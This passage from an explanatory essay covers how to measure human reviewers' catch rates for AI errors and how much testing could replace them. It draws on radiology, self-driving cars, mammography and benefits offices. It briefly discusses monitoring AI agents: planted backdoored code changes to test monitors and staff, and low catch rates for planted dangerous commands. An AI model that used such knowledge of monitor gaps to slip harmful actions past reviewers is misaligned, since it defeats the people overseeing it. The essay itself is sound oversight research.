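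*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms), but their ability to distinguish targets from other items (d′) did not clearly change. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people's attention drifts more often when targets are rare.

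A person reviewing an AI system is looking for a rare target, the AI's mistakes. Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists on a set of scans in which the tool is wrong half the time, and they catch 88% of the errors. If the tool is wrong on 1% of real scans, the hospital would expect them to miss 12 of the 100 errors in 10,000 scans. If the catch rate falls to 70% in daily work, as it did in the clinic, they would miss 30. The test would probably also overstate f, the rate at which they override correct readings, because people override more correct readings when they expect many errors.

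The remedy is to plant errors about as rarely as real ones occur, which makes the test take longer. Even then, if the tool is wrong on 1% of scans, planting errors in another 1% doubles the number of errors the radiologist sees.

Planted cases can also change how people judge the real ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. A third of the images had known answers, and participants got immediate feedback on those. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images throughout. When the researchers increased the share of known images with cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

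A hospital could use this effect to make its radiologists more alert, but it would have to accept more wrongful overrides and keep planting errors, because the catch rate might fall once it stopped. Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

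Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned the result of every case, perhaps because most results confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A hospital might do better to give feedback only on planted errors.

### Tests with AI output

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in an AI programming agent's code. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

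Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so a test with only one or two tasks could have made the same people look careless or excellent. Participants were also poor judges of their own work. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

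An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, reviewers of a good system would rarely be at their most alert, because they see long runs of correct output.

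The experiment did not vary how often the agent made mistakes, and defects were common throughout. Lijo comes closer to testing the effect of rare errors, but with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs of nine figures each. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. This shows the effect of being told errors are rare, and people may respond differently.

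Reviewers can miss most errors in AI output, even in their own field. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were false statements or important omissions.

If an automatic monitor decides what the reviewer sees, tests need to cover the monitor as well as the reviewer. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of an agent's dangerous actions for review and a person stops 90% of those. Together they stop only 9% of the dangerous actions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) therefore proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all the work AI agents do. A company would then report the share of planted flaws that both the monitors and the staff missed. It would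 also report the time from an agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a repair.

### Blind second review

Planting errors tests only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

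To find unexpected errors, the hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of real scans without seeing the tool's reading or the first radiologist's decision. It should sample accepted and overridden readings separately, because overrides are so rare that a single sample would include very few.

Suppose Hospital B checks 400 of its 9,700 accepted readings and finds 33 wrong. That suggests about 800 missed errors in total. It also checks 100 of its 300 overrides and finds that the tool was right in 30, which suggests 90 wrongful overrides and 210 justified ones. The catch rate is then about 210/1,010, or 21%, and the wrongful override rate is about 90/8,990, or 1%. Both rates match the table, and the hospital estimated them without planting any errors.

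The method works less well at Hospital A, where only 20 of the 9,700 accepted readings are wrong. A sample of 400 has a 43% chance of containing none of the 20. Planted errors measure d better when missed errors are that rare.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts assessed 280 pieces of AI-assisted research without knowing how each had been produced. Their agreement averaged 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a second radiologist at Hospital A wrongly faulted 1% of the correct readings that the first had accepted, a review of every accepted scan would report 97 false errors and at most 20 real ones. A third radiologist should therefore decide disputed cases, and the hospital should use later evidence, such as a follow-up scan, when it is available.

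### Testing compliance with the law

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of checklists and experiments that could test compliance with the EU's AI Act. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, reviewers would supervise the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether the reviewers noticed and corrected its errors. The table adds methods that fall between the two.

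| Test | What it can establish | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether training, authority and controls exist | Low | A reviewer can satisfy every item and still miss most errors |
| Routine records | Override rates and time per case | Low | They don't show which decisions were right |
| Planted errors | The catch rate for chosen types of error | Moderate, mainly for preparing realistic cases | They leave out errors nobody thought of |
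| Blind second review | Missed errors and wrongful overrides in real work | High, because experts repeat the work | Experts disagree, and rare errors need large samples |
| Controlled experiment | Whether oversight works, and which design works best | High, including specialists to run it | Results may not apply in another workplace |

The paper suggests starting with a checklist and moving to an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. That would save money, but Hospital B could pass every item while its radiologists missed 79% of the tool's errors. The decision to run the experiment should also depend on how much harm a missed error could do.

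Some duties are hard to test by any method because people disagree about the right answer. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. An employer could still test for one kind of unfairness by planting pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender, giving the man's application a higher AI score, and recording whether recruiters correct the difference.

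It is also unclear how often to repeat a test. The paper mentions software updates and staff changes as possible reasons to retest. An update is a strong reason because a new version of a CT tool may make fewer but different errors, and the radiologists may not catch them at the same rate as the old ones.

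## How much testing should replace a reviewer

The 2019 principle calls for more testing when there is less oversight. A hospital that has measured how often its radiologists catch the CT tool's mistakes can calculate how many more test cases the tool needs if they stop checking it. The calculation starts with what can be concluded from a test in which the tool makes no mistakes.

### The rule of three

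Suppose the tool reads 300 test scans and gets them all right. A tool that is wrong on 1% of scans has a 5% chance of doing that, and a worse tool has a smaller chance. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below about 1%.

If a system makes no errors in n representative, independent cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. A system with an error rate of p gets all n cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

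In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons about keyhole operations. None of the published series he examined reported a major blood-vessel injury that caused a patient to lose a limb or die. But some series were so small that the true rate could have been as high as 12 in 100, and even in the most reassuring series it could have been as high as 4 in 1,000.

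### Adding the reviewer

Let r be the highest residual error the hospital will accept. Without wrongful overrides, the residual error is e(1 − d), so the tool's error rate (e) can be as high as r/(1 − d) with a reviewer whose catch rate is d. By the rule of three, showing that it is no higher takes this many test cases without a failure:

n = 3(1 − d)/r

The table applies the formula to a target of one wrong result in 10,000.

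| Reviewer's catch rate | Highest acceptable AI error rate | Failure-free test cases |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 8,640 | 25,920 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |

The amount of extra testing needed to replace a reviewer depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. A company that removed reviewers with that catch rate would need 4,080 more test cases, an increase of 16%. Removing a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would require five times as much testing.

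### What the formula assumes

The formula treats d as known. A radiologist who catches 70 of 100 planted errors may have a true catch rate as low as 60%, so a cautious hospital would run 12,000 test cases instead of 9,000. The catch rate may also fall in daily work, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In the 80% row, the reviewer might see one error in 2,000 cases. If the catch rate then dropped to 50%, 2.5 wrong results in 10,000 would get through instead of one.

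The formula also ignores wrongful overrides. With f included, it becomes:

n = 3(1 − d − f)/(r − f)

If a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% wrongly overrides one correct result in 20,000, the number of test cases needed doubles to about 12,000. If the rate of wrongful overrides, f, is as large as the permitted error rate, r, no amount of testing is enough. The radiologist who wrongly overrides 3% of correct readings could never be part of a process that has to be right 9,999 times in 10,000. The simple formula therefore best suits work where a wrongful override does little harm, such as blocking an agent's command when the agent can find another way.

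Finally, the test cases have to resemble the real ones. Suppose 10% of the 30,000 test scans are blurred, but 30% of the hospital's scans are. The tool might make all its errors on blurred scans. It read all 3,000 blurred test scans correctly, but with so few, its error rate on them could still be 1 in 1,000. At this hospital, that would mean 3 wrong results in every 10,000 scans, three times the target.

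The cases must also be independent. If the 30,000 scans came from 300 patients with 100 scans each, a tool that misreads one scan because of the patient's anatomy might misread all 100. The number of independent cases would then be closer to 300 than to 30,000.

The same limit applies to any group of patients. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three separately to age groups and to each sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If 150 of the patients in a test have a rare condition and the tool makes no errors on them, the test shows only that its error rate for patients with that condition is below 2%. That is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

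### When the test finds failures

A system can fail a few test cases and still meet the target, but it then needs a longer test. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a table of factors that can replace the 3 in the formula. The table is in the section of its engineering handbook on exponential life distribution tests. The factors are meant for equipment that runs for many hours, but they also work for large numbers of cases with rare errors.

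| Failures allowed | Factor | Cases with no reviewer | Cases with d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 9,480 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 | 15,500 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 91,500 | 18,300 |

The organisation should choose a row before testing starts, because a tester who extends the test after every failure gives a bad system extra chances to pass. The shortest test, with 30,000 cases, often rejects good systems. A system that errs on average once in 30,000 cases has a third of the target error rate, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least one case in that test. It would pass the 91,500-case test about 81% of the time.

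Developers usually repair a system after it fails, and then have to decide how long the next test should be. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies this decision for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. Repeating the same test after each repair is less strict than it sounds, because even unrepaired software would eventually pass by luck.

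Littlewood and Wright therefore make the length of the next test depend on when the failure happened. If it came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing. If it came near the end of the first test, about 2,000 more are enough. They assume that the repair doesn't create serious new faults. Retraining an AI model can change its answers to cases it used to get right, so its developer shouldn't count the earlier successes. Under their rule, the developer would treat the failure as if it had come on the first demand, and the next test would need 6,634 demands without a failure.

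Unlike many users of AI, the reactor's operator had a simulator that produced realistic demands and a way to tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. The target was also modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system without software, which filled the reviewer's role in the formula.

### Cars without drivers

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.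 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a self-driving car safe before release by test-driving alone. A safety researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers also have evidence from design and earlier tests, and test miles add to that evidence. But the researcher agrees that strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

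Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, Waymo had about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence, but Waymo collected nearly all of it after removing the drivers, so little of it was available when the company decided to remove them.

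The data come from crash reports that Waymo must file with the federal regulator, but the company made the comparison itself. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be used to answer Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit because the cars travel only on city streets mapped beforehand. The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

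California removes the driver from autonomous vehicles in stages. It has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and full deployment, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At each testing stage, a manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Trucking Dive reports that some of the new rules took effect on 28 April.

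By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, nearly 300 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. Showing that a car matches the human rate would take about 14 million miles without a serious crash. The mileage requirement can expose a car that fails often, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Support for that claim has to come from the "structured safety case" the state also requires, which is the manufacturer's evidence-based argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

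A safety driver also hides some of the car's errors by preventing crashes. A company that counted only actual crashes would be measuring the car and the driver together, so it wouldn't know how safe the car would be without the driver. Kalra and Paddock note that developers can analyse each takeover afterwards to work out what the car would have done.

### An eye test without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to test for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

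Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and could analyse the results of 819. They compared its results with the judgments of specialists at a separate reading centre, who saw more detailed images of the same eyes. The system detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease, above the target of 85% set beforehand, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, above the target of 82.5%. Only about 200 patients had more than mild disease, so the true detection rate could plausibly have been from 82% to 91%.

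Roughly one result in ten was wrong, a thousand times the error rate in the earlier table. That can still be acceptable, because the disease usually develops slowly and a patient the system misses can be tested again the next year. A false alarm leads to a specialist's examination. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so without the software they may not be tested at all. The regulator has to choose the target r, and the formula then gives only the amount of testing that goes with it.

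### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

Sweden's MASAI trial reduced human review without ending it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast-screening programme. In the trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in an early analysis, this approach cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and, in a later one, it detected 29% more cancers.

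Finding more cancers doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

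HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with double reading, or about 82 women compared with 93. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse. Epocrates reports that AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of all cancers than double reading, which detected 73.8%, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

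The trial compared two complete ways of working, so the researchers didn't need to estimate d or f or assume that either stayed constant. The result already included the effect of any automation bias among the radiologists. This is better evidence than the formula can give, but it took a very large trial and two years of waiting for missed cancers to appear. The result also supports only the change the researchers tested. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so a clinic couldn't use the result to justify removing both.

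### Reducing review in stages

Utah's plan for prescription renewals is a small version of this approach. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. If they found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below 1.2%. But the doctors can count only the errors they notice, so careless review would make the system look safer than it is. If they notice only half the errors, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. In general, the upper limit is 3/(n × d), where n is the number of cases reviewed and d is the share of errors the reviewers notice.

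Suppose a benefits office handles 3,000 renewals a month and wants software to approve the routine ones by itself, with no more than one wrong approval in 1,000. The office could proceed as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | When the office can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Officers decide every case without seeing the software's answer | The software makes no wrong approvals in 3,000 representative cases |
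| Partial release | The software decides a random half of the simplest renewals, and officers decide the other half | Errors and successful appeals are no more common in the software's half |
| Sampling | The software decides all renewals of the kinds tested, and officers recheck a random 10% | The office keeps sampling for as long as it uses the software |

During silent running, a second officer should settle each disagreement between the software and the first officer. The office should also recheck a sample of cases where they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Partial release then uses a randomized comparison, as the MASAI trial did. At this stage the software's answers have real effects, so the office can see problems that silent running couldn't reveal, such as applicants changing what they write once they know software reads it.

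Sampling finds errors late. If officers recheck 10% of approvals and notice every error in them, the software will have made an average of ten wrong approvals by the time they find one, however long that takes. If they notice only half the errors, it will have made 20. An office can tolerate this if it can correct wrong approvals later, but a hospital couldn't accept ten fatal overdoses before it discovered a fault in its pump software.

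The office should decide in advance when to restore full review. For example, it could do so whenever officers find two or more wrong approvals in a month's sample of 300. If the software were only just meeting its target, this would happen by chance in about 4% of months. If the error rate rose to 1%, the rule would restore review within the first month 80% of the time. The office should also restore full review after a software update, a change in the benefit rules or a single very harmful mistake, without waiting for the next sample.

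An office can restore full review only if it has enough officers. At ten minutes per case, checking the sample takes 50 hours a month and checking every case takes 500. An office that has dismissed most of its officers can't find the other 450 hours at short notice. An office should therefore either keep enough trained staff for full review or accept that renewals will wait while it repairs the software.

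### What stricter governance adds

The 2019 principle calls for stricter governance as well as more testing. Testing estimates how often a system fails, and governance ensures that someone outside the project can check that estimate and act if it is wrong. The accountability section of the European Commission's summary of the guidelines calls for systems that auditors can examine and accessible redress for people harmed by them.

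Auditors can discover that the test cases were too easy, or that the developer had used some of them to train the model. Incident reports reveal failures that the tests didn't include. They are most useful when the law requires them and defines which incidents count, as with crashes of self-driving cars in the United States. Waymo's reports are public, so other researchers can repeat its calculations.

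Appeals let affected people get mistakes corrected, but if as few people appeal as the Cigna complaint alleges, appeals are a poor guide to how many mistakes there are. An organisation that has removed its reviewers should therefore check a random sample of decisions as well as those that people contest.

Somebody also needs the power to respond when an automated system breaks the rules. According to the California DMV, the state's new rules create a process for police to issue notices when self-driving cars commit moving violations. When a car has no driver, police have nobody at the scene to fine.

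### New conditions and rare harms

Passing a test gives little evidence of how a system will perform in conditions the test left out. A hospital that tests its CT tool on old scans doesn't learn how the tool will perform with the scanner it buys next year. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating software that has passed as though its failure rate were certain to be below the target. There is a small chance that the rate is higher, and the rule of three doesn't limit how much higher.

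Ordinary testing also can't measure very rare harms. To show that a system meets a target of one fatal error in a million cases, a hospital would need to test 3 million cases without a failure if there is no reviewer, or 600,000 if a reviewer catches 80% of errors. Few hospitals could run either test. The rest would need a physical safeguard, such as a fixed dose limit in the pump, so that safety doesn't depend on a failure rate they can't measure.

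This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but only if they notice unfamiliar failures. Allegheny's call screeners offset a software fault that nobody had predicted, while most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice that the AI had stopped working. A reviewer's catch rate for familiar kinds of planted error doesn't show whether they would notice an unfamiliar one, but an organisation could test this by planting a kind its reviewers have never seen.

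### Whether a person is owed

Some people object to replacing a reviewer with tests even if the tests are perfect. They think a person who loses a benefit or goes to prison is entitled to a decision by someone who can listen to them and take responsibility. Reuben Binns, who studies the law and ethics of algorithms, connects this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own merits. An algorithm applies patterns from earlier cases, so it may overlook a circumstance that none of those cases contained. The legal scholar Aziz Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one, since human decisions can be worse.

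If the objection is right, higher accuracy can't resolve it. But the objection also applies to many existing reviews. A doctor who rejects a claim in 1.2 seconds has neither checked it accurately nor listened to the patient. Resolving the objection would take a conversation with someone who has time and authority, which an organisation could offer on appeal instead of before every decision.

An appeal may come too late, however, because a family that loses its income can be evicted before anyone hears its case. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, resolved in 2025 that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them. When a decision would end a benefit, the office could keep paying until the appeal is over, or require an officer to hear the claimant before payments stop. The software could still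 approve claims alone, because an approved claimant has no reason to want a hearing.

### Whether to check every decision

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, argues that checking each decision before it takes effect is usually the wrong way to control AI. Palmer compares it to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. The law kept vehicles at walking pace and so removed most of their benefit. Palmer thinks the particular danger of AI is that it can repeat the same error many times, and that testing, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system would control this danger better. The exception, for Palmer, is a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone. In those cases, a person should hear from whoever is affected and be able to change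 the outcome.

Palmer is right that repeated errors are easier to see across many decisions than in one. In Anthropic's test, a classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did, which suggests that a human check isn't always the best one available. But a circuit breaker works only if something detects the fault, and monitoring can't detect when a lender wrongly refuses a loan.

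Palmer also proposes review by a different AI model, which could provide "the same or greater benefit" than a person. An organisation can test this claim by planting errors and measuring the second model's d and f. The second model would catch few of the first model's errors if it tended to make the same ones.

### Green's burden of proof

Ben Green's review of oversight policies found that they often expect too much of people. Green (2021) proposes that government agencies be required to show that their reviewers help, in a process with two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show that empirical evidence supports the oversight it plans. Then the public must be able to review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Green calls this a move from human oversight to institutional oversight.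 Until the agency has evidence, it can't count on the reviewer, so d in the testing formula would be zero and a target of 1 in 10,000 would require all 30,000 test cases.

Green's reasons are partly practical. He told the Financial Times that people who oversee automated decisions on Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). An agency that had to measure how well its reviewers perform under their real workload would discover such a problem before the public did.

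An agency can get some evidence about human oversight before it begins by planting errors in old cases and having its staff review them in the time they will have in practice. But people may behave differently once the system is in use, so the approval should expire unless later measurements confirm the first ones.

Cost is a more serious problem, because a small council can't afford to run a trial with thousands of cases for every piece of software. Several councils could share a trial, but a catch rate measured in an office with 20 cases a day doesn't apply to an office with 200. Public approval is also a weak protection for people with little political influence, since voters may readily accept a system that wrongly stops other people's benefits.

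Waiting for proof can also do harm if existing decisions are worse than those made with the new system. In the Colorado trial, children whose social workers could see a risk score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A ban on using the score until someone had proved its value would have delayed that benefit. The county got its evidence by showing social workers the score for a random half of households. Green's rule would work better if it allowed limited trials like that one before full approval, with a fixed end date and a plan for withdrawing the system if the results were poor.
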